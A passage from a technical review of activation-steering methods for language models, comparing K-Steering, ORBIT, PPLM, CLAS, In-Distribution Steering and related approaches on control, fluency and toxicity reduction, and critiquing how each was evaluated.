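With a classifier that has hidden layers, the direction of the edit can also depend on the hidden state. Consider the score $s(h) = \max(0, h_1) + \max(0, h_2)$, which a network with two ReLU units could compute. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $h = (1, -1)$, $(0, 1)$ at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$. At $(-1, -1)$ the gradient is zero, so the classifier provides no direction where the score is lowest. Real networks have enough units to make a zero gradient unlikely, but their gradients can still be weak or erratic far from the training data.

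Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, used a classifier of this type to steer towards several attributes at once. Their method, K-Steering, has a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and one output logit $g_k$ per attribute. They train it on the last token's hidden state but apply it to every token when steering. The user lists the attributes to promote, $T^+$, and those to avoid, $T^-$, and the program lowers the loss

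$$L(h) = -\frac{1}{|T^+|}\sum_{k \in T^+} g_k(h) + \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{k \in T^-} g_k(h)$$

by gradient steps of decreasing size:

$$h_{n+1} = h_n - \alpha\, \gamma^n\, \nabla L(h_n)$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, for example, the tenth step has 13 per cent of the first step's weight. The loss uses logits instead of log-probabilities, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier's confidence increases. The loss provides no stopping criterion, and the result depends heavily on $\alpha$.

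If the classifier were linear, the gradient of this loss would be a constant vector, and K-Steering would add the same vector to every hidden state. Any advantage over adding a fixed vector must therefore come from the classifier's non-linear decision boundaries.

The program averages the loss over all tokens, which Oozeer and colleagues describe as a way to take the whole text into account. However, the classifier scores each token's hidden state separately, so each token's gradient depends only on its own hidden state and is divided by the number of tokens. Averaging therefore makes each edit smaller as the text grows, without coordinating the edits across tokens.

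K-Steering needs far more computation than adding a vector, but it needs far less than PPLM because it backpropagates only through the classifier, not the language model. For Llama 3.2 3B and ten attributes, the classifier has about 850,000 weights. One forward and one backward pass through it take less than a thousandth of the arithmetic the language model needs for a token.

If following the curve matters, more gradient steps should help. Oozeer and colleagues tested six pairs of debating styles on Llama 3.2 3B, steering towards one style and away from the other. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1 for the success, strength and coherence of the change. Single-step K-Steering averaged 0.75 with its best setting for each pair, while versions with up to ten smaller steps averaged 0.73. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds a mean difference, averaged 0.78. The comparison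 isn't exact, because the multi-step runs edited only layer 14 and the others edited all layers, but it gives no sign that following the curve helps.

### Removing an attribute by reflection

K-Steering has a second version for removing an attribute, which takes one gradient and no step size. If $v$ is the gradient of the avoided attribute's logit, the program replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

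This is a reflection that reverses the component of $h$ along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(-2, 1)$.

If the component along $v$ is already negative, reflection makes it positive and, at least for a nearly linear classifier, raises the score of the attribute that the user wants to avoid. Checking the sign first would prevent this. The hyperplane of reflection also passes through the origin, which may be far from the classifier's decision boundary.

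Reflection scored higher than deleting the component along a mean difference for six of ten debating styles and lower for the other four. For six conversational tones, it scored the same on one and lower on five, mostly by small margins. The largest gap was for the expert tone, where reflection scored 0.43 and deletion scored 0.70.

### Value functions and prototypes

A classifier can be replaced by a model that predicts how a response will turn out. RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a value function $V(h)$ on hidden states to estimate the reward of the finished response. During generation, the program takes gradient steps that raise this estimate,

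$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\, \nabla_h V(h)$$

The value function plays the same role as the prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues, but it is used to edit the hidden state rather than to reweight tokens. This avoids scoring each candidate, though the edits can push the hidden state into regions where the value function's estimates are unreliable.

Iterative steps don't always mean that the direction is free to vary. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, edit the queries of attention heads. They first convert each query into a long list of features, most of them zero, using a network called a sparse autoencoder. The average feature vector $c_k$ of the texts with attribute $k$ serves as that attribute's prototype. The probability of an attribute falls with the squared distance from its prototype:

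$$P(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - c_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z - c_j \rVert^2}}$$

The program then climbs the gradient of the target's log-probability. When the squares are multiplied out, the term $\lVert z \rVert^2$ cancels, and the gradient for target $T$ is

$$\nabla_z \log P(T \mid z) = 2\Bigl(c_T - \sum_j P(j \mid z)\, c_j\Bigr)$$

This is the gradient of a linear softmax classifier, like the one in PPLM's sentiment model. With only two attributes, it always points along the difference between the prototypes, which is a mean difference in feature space. With three or more, the direction depends on the current probabilities. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas tested short, safe and long paths through a grid, so their direction could vary, but it was always a combination of three fixed vectors.

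The method moves the features toward the prototype in gradual steps because moving them straight there made the outputs less diverse. The choice to edit queries may matter more than the gradual steps. In the paper's tests, editing queries was about as successful as editing the residual stream and changed the next-token distribution less.

### Several attributes at once

The simplest way to combine classifiers is to add their log-probabilities:

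$$\log p(a_1, \dots, a_K \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(a_k \mid h)$$

For linear classifiers, the gradient is $\sum_k (1 - p_k)\, w_k$, where $p_k$ is the current probability of attribute $k$. Attributes that are already present therefore contribute little to the gradient, which depends mostly on those that are missing.

The equation holds only if the attributes are independent given the hidden state. Suppose a response can be brief or detailed but not both, and the classifiers give each a probability of 0.5. The sum gives a probability of 0.25 that the response is both, but the true probability is zero. The program would then edit the hidden state towards a combination that can't exist.

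Even attributes that are compatible in principle can interfere because their directions overlap. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between mean differences for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. It ranged from $-0.45$ for concise and expert to 0.46 for casual and empathetic. If the program adds two vectors of length 1 whose cosine similarity is $s$, the hidden state's component along each vector rises by $1 + s$. The increase is 0.55 for concise and expert but 1.46 for casual and empathetic, so the same strength can be too weak for one pair and too strong for another.

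The smallest-edit formula extends to this case if the classifiers are linear. The smallest edit that raises both components by exactly 1 has length $\sqrt{2/(1+s)}$, which is 1.91 for the first pair and 1.17 for the second. Opposed attributes need larger edits, which probably damage the text more. Cheng and colleagues leave such joint constraints for later work.

Unequal vector lengths make the problem worse. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest mean difference for a set of personality traits was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. If two vectors with lengths of 2.8 and 1 had a cosine similarity of $-0.45$, adding both would change the component along the shorter vector by $1 - 2.8 \times 0.45 = -0.26$, which would reduce the attribute that vector was meant to increase.

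K-Steering is meant to avoid these problems by learning all the attributes in one classifier, but its training data limit what it can learn about combinations. Each training response has one label, and the softmax treats the labels as mutually exclusive. The classifier can learn what separates concise responses from expert ones, but it gets no examples of responses that are both.

ORBIT combines mean differences without a trained classifier. For each token, it ignores attributes whose directions already have a positive component in the hidden state. It adds up the remaining directions, giving more weight to those with the most negative components, then rotates the part of the hidden state that lies in the space of these attributes towards this sum. The rotation doesn't change the hidden state's length, but an optional extra push does. The user can add an attribute by collecting contrasting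 examples of it, whereas K-Steering requires a new classifier.

### Does K-Steering work?

Oozeer and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to generate two datasets. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that suit various conversational tones, and DebateMix has 978 questions that suit ten debating styles. They compared K-Steering with CAA, averaging CAA's vectors when steering towards more than one attribute.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers calibrated the strength $\alpha$ separately for each method and combination of attributes. They used a search that halved the range of possible strengths in each of 12 rounds. In every round, GPT-4o mini rated 20 responses for coherence, and the search tried a smaller value if more than one response fell below a threshold. Each method therefore ran at roughly the highest strength that kept its text coherent.

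To measure success, they trained a second classifier on the model's *final* layer and recorded how much steering raised its average probability for the wanted attributes. The cells give the increase for K-Steering, then for CAA:

| Attributes wanted | ToneBank, OLMo 2 7B | ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | ToneBank, Mistral 7B | DebateMix, OLMo 2 7B | DebateMix, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.46 / 0.24 | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.02 |
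| 2 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.08 |

K-Steering led in 14 of 15 cases. It did not lead for Mistral with two tones, although Oozeer and colleagues claim a lead for all models and numbers of attributes. The average falls from one attribute to three partly because the second classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the average for three attributes can't exceed 0.33.

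Oozeer and colleagues computed edits with one activation classifier and scored them with a second, trained on separate examples. This rules out optimising the edits directly against the test, but the second classifier has the same architecture and the same kind of training data as the first, so it could rely on the same shortcuts. The residual stream may also carry part of the edit to the final layer, which would raise the score without changing the generated words. Oozeer and colleagues note that generated text may be less sensitive to steering than the residual stream.

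They therefore used GPT-4o mini to rate the text itself. For each row and column of the table, they took the combination of attributes on which the second classifier measured the largest difference between the methods. The ratings matched the classifier on which method was better in 10 of 15 cases. Coin flips would match it at least that often about 15 per cent of the time. Agreement should also have been easiest in these cases, because the differences were largest. The evidence for K-Steering is weakest for combinations of three attributes, which it was designed to handle. There, the ratings matched the classifier in only two of five cases and favoured CAA in the other three.

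On 171 MMLU questions, both models tested had exactly the same average accuracy with K-Steering as without it, for one, two and three tones. CAA lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.3 per cent to as low as 52.8 per cent. K-Steering may preserve knowledge unusually well, or its edits may have been too weak to change many answers.

Ghasemi and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o mini rating each wanted attribute from 0 to 10. The scores for ToneBank on Llama 3.2 3B, which both teams tested, reverse the original ranking:

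| Tones wanted | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |

Across three models, two datasets and one to three attributes, K-Steering scored lower than CAA in 17 of 18 cases and tied in the other. Ghasemi and colleagues had an interest in ORBIT doing well, but less obviously in which of its rivals came last. They explain the result by saying that training models to follow instructions makes them absorb the gradient's push, but they did not test this. On Qwen 2.5 7B, K-Steering's scores were within 0.2 points of the unsteered model's in every case, so calibration may have produced edits too small to matter.

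ORBIT's advantage did not hold in a third comparison. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) tested methods for making Mistral 7B reason step by step in a chosen language. It scored each method by the harmonic mean of success and relevance, so a method had to do well on both to score highly. CAA averaged 77.9 out of 100, K-Steering 77.6 and ORBIT 59.9. K-Steering's score ranged from 26.9 to 94.9 depending on the language. The paper's own method, which adjusts its edits to the context, averaged 92.5, but asking Mistral to reason step by step in the chosen language scored 98.3.

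## How well control works and what it costs in fluency

Steering works if the text has the desired attribute and still reads well. Dathathri and colleagues measured both for PPLM in an ablation study on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. They compared the unmodified model with ranking alone (generating ten passages and keeping the best), activation updates alone, and the two together.

### PPLM's ablation

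For topics, each variant generated 420 passages from 20 openings such as "In summary", with word lists as attribute models. For sentiment, each generated 90 passages from 15 openings. Nine professional annotators compared passages in pairs, without knowing which variant had generated them, and chose the one that fitted the attribute better, "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority answer was used. The annotators also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5.

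| | On topic (%) | Fluency | Perplexity | Right sentiment (%) | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1 | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3 | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Ranking only | 15.8 | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5 | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Updates only | 46.9 | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6 | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Updates and ranking | 51.7 | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7 | 3.29 | 46.6 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the updates. Ranking added less than five percentage points with or without them, which is surprisingly little. If every unsteered passage had an 11.1 per cent chance of being on topic, a perfect ranker that kept the best three of ten would have reached about 36 per cent. The word-list score is therefore a poor measure of whether a passage is on topic, yet following its gradient quadrupled the share of on-topic passages.

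Steering worked much better for some topics than for others. With updates and ranking, 69 per cent of the politics passages were on topic, but only 27 per cent of the military ones were. GPT-2 already wrote about politics in 20 per cent of unsteered passages and about the military in 4 per cent, which may explain part of the gap. However, the share of passages about computers rose from 8 to 64 per cent, so steering can also work well for topics that are rare in unsteered text.

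For sentiment, ranking and updates contributed about equally on average, but updates worked better for positive text and ranking for negative text. Unmodified GPT-2 produced positive text in 4 per cent of cases and negative text in 35 per cent. Updates alone raised these shares to 42 and 38 per cent, and ranking alone raised them to 28 and 55 per cent. Ranking works well when the model already produces the attribute often, whereas updates helped most when it rarely did.

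A third attribute was clickbait, the style of headlines that tease the reader into clicking. With the updates alone, the share of clickbait fell from 36 to 33 per cent instead of rising, and fluency fell from 3.46 to 2.85. With updates and ranking combined, the share was 61 per cent, compared with 49 for ranking alone. The updates may have made the passages vary more in how much they resembled clickbait, which would give the ranking a wider range to select from, but the experiment can't confirm this.

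### Why perplexity missed the damage

Updates alone lowered the fluency of the sentiment passages from 3.54 to 2.79, but perplexity barely changed (42.1 to 41.8) and so did not reflect the loss.

One reason is that repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict, so repetition can lower perplexity while annoying readers. Another is that perplexity varied widely between passages, with a standard deviation of about 35 around those averages. The mismatch is even clearer with a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned on human judgements to write positive text. Its passages had a perplexity of 217, five times that of PPLM's updates, but annotators rated them more fluent, at 3.31 compared with 2.79.

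Ranking restored much of the lost fluency, raising the score from 2.79 to 3.29, so some of PPLM's published fluency comes from discarding lower-ranked passages. A chatbot that must answer with its first attempt would score closer to 2.79.

The human ratings are noisy. PPLM's sentiment passages scored 3.29 for fluency and 73.7 per cent for sentiment accuracy when annotators compared them with passages from the other variants, but 3.75 and 61.1 per cent when the comparison was with a weighted-decoding baseline. Dathathri and colleagues drew PPLM's passages from the same variant both times, so the ratings probably depend on what a passage appears beside. A difference of two or three tenths between separate comparisons therefore means little, but the drop of 0.75 came from a single comparison and is much harder to dismiss.

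An automatic sentiment classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews, also showed an improvement, but a smaller one than the human ratings did. It labelled 52.2 per cent of unsteered passages with the intended sentiment, and 78.8 per cent of those with updates and ranking. If such a classifier must label every passage positive or negative, a neutral passage counts as a success about half the time. Human annotators could answer "neither", so their scores started much lower and rose by 54 points instead of 27.

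### PPLM against CTRL and weighted decoding

Dathathri and colleagues also compared the full method, with updates and ranking, with three alternatives. Each row gives the results of a separate comparison:

| Alternative | Attribute | Success, alternative (%) | Success, PPLM (%) | Fluency, alternative | Fluency, PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Topic | 50.0 | 56.0 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| CTRL | Sentiment | 76.7 | 70.0 | 3.54 | 3.36 |
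| Weighted decoding | Topic | 35.7 | 47.8 | 3.48 | 3.87 |
| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 18.9 | 61.1 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned for positivity | Positive sentiment | 13.3 | 84.4 | 3.31 | 3.68 |

PPLM and CTRL controlled sentiment and topic about equally well. CTRL supplied only 30 sentiment passages, so its lead on sentiment was 23 successes against 21. On topics, CTRL's success depended on how well a control code fitted the topic. Every religion passage generated with its Christianity code was on topic, but only 25 per cent of the passages generated with its legal code were. PPLM needed no retraining and only a word list or a few thousand extra parameters, so matching a model almost five times as large was a good result.

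The weighted-decoding baseline was weak, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. For topics, it multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 and sampled from the five most probable tokens. For sentiment, it multiplied each candidate's probability by the classifier's score, and the result was no better than unsteered GPT-2. One more token barely changes the average that the classifier scores, so the candidates' scores were nearly equal. PPLM also ranked its samples, which the baseline did not, but updates alone still reached 39.6 per cent in the ablation, about twice the baseline's figure. The paper concluded that shifting activations works better than reweighting the output, but two years later FUDGE outperformed PPLM on topics by reweighting the output with a predictor trained on unfinished text.

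The fine-tuned model's result is less certain than the others because a supplementary table lists its success rate as 26.7 per cent, twice the figure above. PPLM's success rate is much higher than either figure.

### Reducing toxicity

Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 away from toxicity without using ranking, so the results show the effect of the updates alone. Four volunteers labelled 50 passages for each prompt, before and after steering.

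Ten of the prompts were adversarial triggers, strings of near-nonsense that an optimisation procedure had found to provoke racist text. Toxic passages after these prompts fell from 318 of 500 (63.6 per cent) to 23 (4.6 per cent). The other three prompts were each a single word naming a group of people. Toxic passages fell from 5 of 50 to 3 after "Asians" and from 6 to 2 after "Jews", but rose from 4 to 5 after "Blacks". None of these three changes was statistically significant. Across the three prompts, toxic passages fell from 15 of 150 to 10.

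The large effect on the triggers may be weak evidence about toxicity in ordinary use. The procedure tuned each trigger to the exact computation of the unmodified model, so almost any change to the cached activations might have made the trigger ineffective. The experiment did not include random updates of the same size, which would have tested this.

A larger test, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had models continue each one many times, and scored the results with Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. PPLM and further training on non-toxic text were among the more effective methods, and both did better than banning a list of offensive words. But some openings still led to highly toxic text with every method.

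*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) improved on PPLM, controlling text more strongly and generating it more than 30 times as fast. It uses a small language model trained with one control code for the wanted attribute and another for its opposite. GeDi compares each possible next token's probabilities under the two codes and uses Bayes' rule to compute attribute scores for all of these tokens at once.

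Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two fine-tuned language models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. Their method adds the difference between the two models' logits to those of the main model:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

In the DExperts paper's tests on RealToxicityPrompts, PPLM barely reduced toxicity, and it was so slow that it was run on only a tenth of the prompts. DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, with lower perplexity. PPLM had done better in the earlier test on prompts from the same collection. The most likely reason for the difference is its sensitivity to step size and other settings, which also makes any single figure for PPLM hard to trust.

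### When the toxicity score is the target

These tests all used an automatic classifier to judge success. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared such scores with human judgement. Simple methods could lower the automatic scores considerably, but after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that some passages still received. Much of the remaining "toxicity" was classifier error, so lowering the scores further would have helped readers little.

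Welbl and colleagues found that detoxified models became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with several methods, including PPLM and GeDi. Detoxification raised perplexity more on African American English than on English associated with white speakers.

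Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the training data. Toxicity datasets contain many harmless texts that annotators marked as toxic because they mention a minority group or use its dialect. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect as evidence of toxicity, so steering away from what it labels toxic suppresses the dialect too. This is the same shortcut problem as with sarcasm and house style, but here it harms particular speakers. Average perplexity over mostly standard English would hardly reflect that harm.

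### Why strong steering damages text

During training, a language model's layers process only hidden states that come from text. A large enough edit produces a hidden state that no text would produce, and the later layers were not trained to handle it.

Normalisation shows one way in which this goes wrong. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Suppose a program adds a vector of length $\alpha$ at right angles to the hidden state $h$. The original hidden state then accounts for

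$$\frac{\lVert h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \alpha^2}$$

of the squared length of the sum. If $h$ has a length of 10, this share is 80 per cent at $\alpha = 5$, 50 per cent at $\alpha = 10$ and 10 per cent at $\alpha = 30$. After rescaling, little is left of what distinguished one token from another. The later layers receive almost the same vector at every position, which probably explains why oversteered models so often repeat a single word.

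Errors also accumulate because each new token depends on steered text and altered cache entries, so a steering strength that is safe for a one-word answer can ruin a paragraph.

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) measures how far steered hidden states are from those the same model produces when a prompt asks for the wanted attributes. The distance is the effort needed to move one set of points onto the other, in the two dimensions where the points vary most. When the model had to produce two attributes at once, unsteered hidden states were 24.9 from the prompted ones, and those steered with constant vectors were 28.5 away. Constant steering thus moved the hidden states further from the prompted ones, even though it brought the model's predictions somewhat closer.

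A linear classifier's score does not reflect any of this, since a longer edit along $w$ always raises it. The score can also rise with little change in the text. Cheng and colleagues' single-layer edits satisfied the probe but often failed to change the language. When PPLM's updates followed the gradient of a clickbait classifier, annotators found the writing worse but no more like clickbait.

### How narrow the useful range is

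Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped these failures with ASTEER, a dataset that combines 150 concepts with 50 prompts and contains 1.4 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They steered with mean differences at 45 strengths and with linear probes at 18. They used GPT-5-nano to sort the responses into three groups: understeered, where the concept is missing; successful; and oversteered, where the response no longer answers the prompt coherently. The labels agreed well with human judgement on a sample of 600. They left out prompts whose unsteered response already showed the concept.

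As steering strength increased, understeering steadily gave way to oversteering. The success rate rose and then fell, but stayed low throughout. Averaged over all the strengths tested, between 11 and 23 per cent of responses succeeded, depending on the model and method. The range of strengths that worked was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. The prompt also mattered, but less than the concept.

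Surface features, such as writing in capitals or using emojis, were the hardest to control. Steering them succeeded in 7 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with 13 to 30 per cent for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question. Success rates for personas and topics were close to those for discourse features. Capitals may be harder to control than a caring persona because they must appear in every word, whereas a response can show a persona in many ways. A judge may also be quicker to accept a persona.

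Steering strengths don't transfer from one set-up to another. On two of the models, probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times as large as mean-difference vectors did. On the third model, the probe strengths were less than a twentieth of those on the other two. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the vectors' lengths, since a probe's weights have no natural scale.

The usual solution is to try many strengths and judge complete responses. Fan and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the first few tokens. Their predictor, SteerBoost, works as follows:

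1. The steered model generates six tokens.
2. The unsteered model processes the same tokens, so any difference between the two sets of hidden states comes from the edit.
3. The program measures that difference at several layers and tokens. The measurements include its size and how closely it follows the steering vector.
4. An ensemble of decision trees predicts whether the full response would be understeered, successful or oversteered.

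For mean differences, the predictor reached an F1 score of about 0.8, averaged over the three outcomes, and about 0.72 on concepts not in its training data. Probe steering was harder to predict, with F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on new concepts. The predictor correctly identified 87 to 93 per cent of oversteered responses but misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of successful ones as understeered. The direction in which the hidden states moved was more informative than the distance. Over three quarters of the useful information came from the first two tokens, so signs of oversteering appear long before a reader could notice that the text is failing.

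A program can use these predictions to decide which strengths to try first. With up to 20 full attempts per prompt, this search found a successful strength 98 per cent as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating 11 per cent as many tokens. It also used about 40 per cent as many tokens as a more realistic comparison, which tries strengths in ascending order and stops at the first success. The predictor-guided search still needs a second model to judge each attempt, so it is more useful for setting up a system than for answering a user.

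### Keeping hidden states within the normal range

Another approach uses the hidden state to set the steering strength separately for each token. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) steers as strongly as possible while keeping hidden states within the range that prompts with the wanted behaviour produce.

They first collect the last token's hidden state for many such prompts. Hidden states have too many dimensions for reliable distances, so a principal component analysis reduces them to the few directions that account for about 40 per cent of the variation. In this smaller space the program uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a departure as larger if the examples rarely vary in that direction. The limit $\epsilon$ is the distance within which 95 per cent of the examples lie. For a steering vector $v$, here a mean difference, the strength is

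$$\alpha = \max\{\alpha : d(h + \alpha v) \le \epsilon\}$$

The squared distance is a quadratic function of $\alpha$, so the program can solve for the limit directly. Suppose that, after rescaling, the examples centre on $(0, 0)$, the hidden state is at $(-3, 1)$, the steering vector is $(1, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 2$. The condition is then $(\alpha - 3)^2 + 1 \le 4$, and its largest solution is $\alpha = 3 + \sqrt{3}$, about 4.7. If the hidden state is at $(-3, 3)$ instead, no strength satisfies the condition, so the program uses $\alpha = 3$, which brings the hidden state as close as possible to the centre.

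The first answer goes past the centre to the far edge of the normal range. LiSeCo instead makes the smallest edit that meets its target. In-Distribution Steering also pulls a hidden state back if it has already gone too far. From $(3, 1)$, for example, the formula gives $\alpha = -1.3$. However, the limit doesn't cover the directions that the principal component analysis discarded, so an edit can leave the normal range in those directions undetected.

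Vogels and colleagues tested the method on three sets of open-ended questions with six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. A control score of 1 means that steering corrected every response that lacked the wanted behaviour, and a negative score means that it made matters worse. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Method | Control score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
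| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Mean difference, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Mean difference, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |

The method gave the most control but not the lowest perplexity. Raising the constant strength from 1 to 1.5 reduced control on average, as expected once strength passes its most effective level. In the worst case, Llama 3.2 1B on the refusal questions, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.05.

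MERA, the probe-based method that edits only when an estimated error is too high, produced repeated fragments of words on the refusal questions, and its perplexity reached 27.5 on one model. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to excessive steering strength. On Gemma 2 2B, MERA's average strength for these questions was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for their own method. Yet its average was also 0.28 for questions about short-term rewards, where perplexity stayed at 3.9. Strength alone therefore does not explain the failure, because the effect of a given strength can also depend on the steering vector.

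The setup of the comparison also favoured In-Distribution Steering. Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA on a collection of spam messages and did not recalibrate it for the other tasks. They also tried only two constant strengths. On the refusal questions, a constant strength of 1 matched or beat In-Distribution Steering on three of the six models, with lower perplexity. A tuned constant might have narrowed the gap further.

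### Learning the strength from examples

Contextual Linear Activation Steering, or CLAS, learns how strongly to steer. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed unit-length direction $d$ at each layer and compute its strength from the current hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\, d$$

Training adjusts only the vector $c$ and the number $c_0$, so that the steered model gives a high probability to example responses with the wanted behaviour. Ten example responses were enough in most of the experiments, though finding $d$ also took up to 200 labelled prompts. Training took 195 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while a search for the best constant strength took 3,910 seconds because it must generate and judge complete responses.

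Hsu and colleagues used 11 tasks with 50 test prompts each. The table shows the average success rate in per cent, leaving out a task on which both fine-tuning methods failed. LoRA and ReFT are fine-tuning methods that train small additions to a model's weights and to its activations respectively:

| Model | Constant strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
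| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

CLAS had no clear advantage over a constant steering strength for simple attributes. Its success rate was 87.5 per cent against 86.0 for positive sentiment, and 77.0 against 81.8 for pompous vocabulary. It helped with more complex behaviour, raising step-by-step reasoning on maths problems from 42 to 76 per cent and translation from 43 to 65. PPLM's original attributes are simple ones, so a well-chosen constant is already good enough for them.

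Part of the improvement may have little to do with the steering direction. When Hsu and colleagues replaced $d$ with a random vector on Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded in 25 per cent of cases with a constant strength and 63 per cent with learned strengths. On six of the 11 tasks, random directions did nearly as well as the probe's direction. CLAS learns from complete example responses, as fine-tuning does, and some of its success comes from that training. Making the strength adaptive is not enough by itself. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which multiplies a constant by a probe's output, performed about as well as the constant alone.

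A different team extended the idea to several attributes in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. The learned strengths tended to shrink towards zero on their tasks, so the team had to add a penalty that pulled the strengths towards the best constant strength. The penalty greatly improved control, and CLAS with the penalty beat constant steering on all nine models tested, by 1.3 to 21.9 points.

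### Detection, steering and prompting compared

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on the same concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For steering, a language model rated each response on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so steering strong enough to ruin the text scores zero.

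Mean differences and linear probes were both excellent at detecting concepts, with almost equal accuracy, but they steered much less well than fine-tuning or a prompt that asked for the concept. Probes were among the weakest steering methods, well behind mean differences. A likely reason is that a probe's direction depends on how hidden states vary within each class as well as on what separates the classes.

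Later studies have not consistently found that gap. In the ASTEER experiments, mean differences succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time on Qwen3 1.7B and probes 10.7 per cent, but probes did slightly better on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. These averages cover a different range of strengths for each method, so small differences mean little. Fan and colleagues also chose broader concepts, because they considered many of AxBench's too specific to fit most prompts. In the 11 tasks of Hsu and colleagues, constant steering averaged 68.0 per cent with logistic probes and 66.6 per cent with mean differences. With learned strengths, probes averaged 76.1 per cent and mean differences 76.4 per cent.

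Directions that steer well do not necessarily detect well either. Hsu and colleagues tested the directions that LoRA and ReFT had learned as detectors. Their accuracy in classifying prompts, averaged over all layers, was 68 to 74 per cent, compared with 64 to 69 per cent for random directions or single neurons. The probe directions that CLAS used scored 93 to 97 per cent.

The most recent comparisons with prompting are more favourable to steering than AxBench was. In the nine-model study, CLAS did better than prompting on seven models when steering towards one attribute. For 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour, the average scores out of 100 were:

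| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CLAS, strengths trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| CLAS, strengths trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant mean differences | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

Steering beat prompting only when the strengths for both attributes were learned together or one after the other. This required example responses with both attributes, while prompting did not. The largest of the nine models has 14 billion parameters. Prompting would probably be harder to beat on bigger models, which tend to follow instructions more reliably.

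Steering also lowered scores on benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, even when the text remained relevant. On four such benchmarks, two Llama models averaged 70.7 per cent without steering, 41.6 per cent with constant vectors added for two attributes, and 63.9 per cent with the jointly trained strengths.

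## Why the direction that detects a concept may not steer it best

In AxBench, probes detected concepts about as well as mean differences did but steered much less effectively. Probes are trained only to separate two groups of hidden states, and a direction that separates them well may work poorly for moving a hidden state from one group to the other.

### The discriminant and the mean difference

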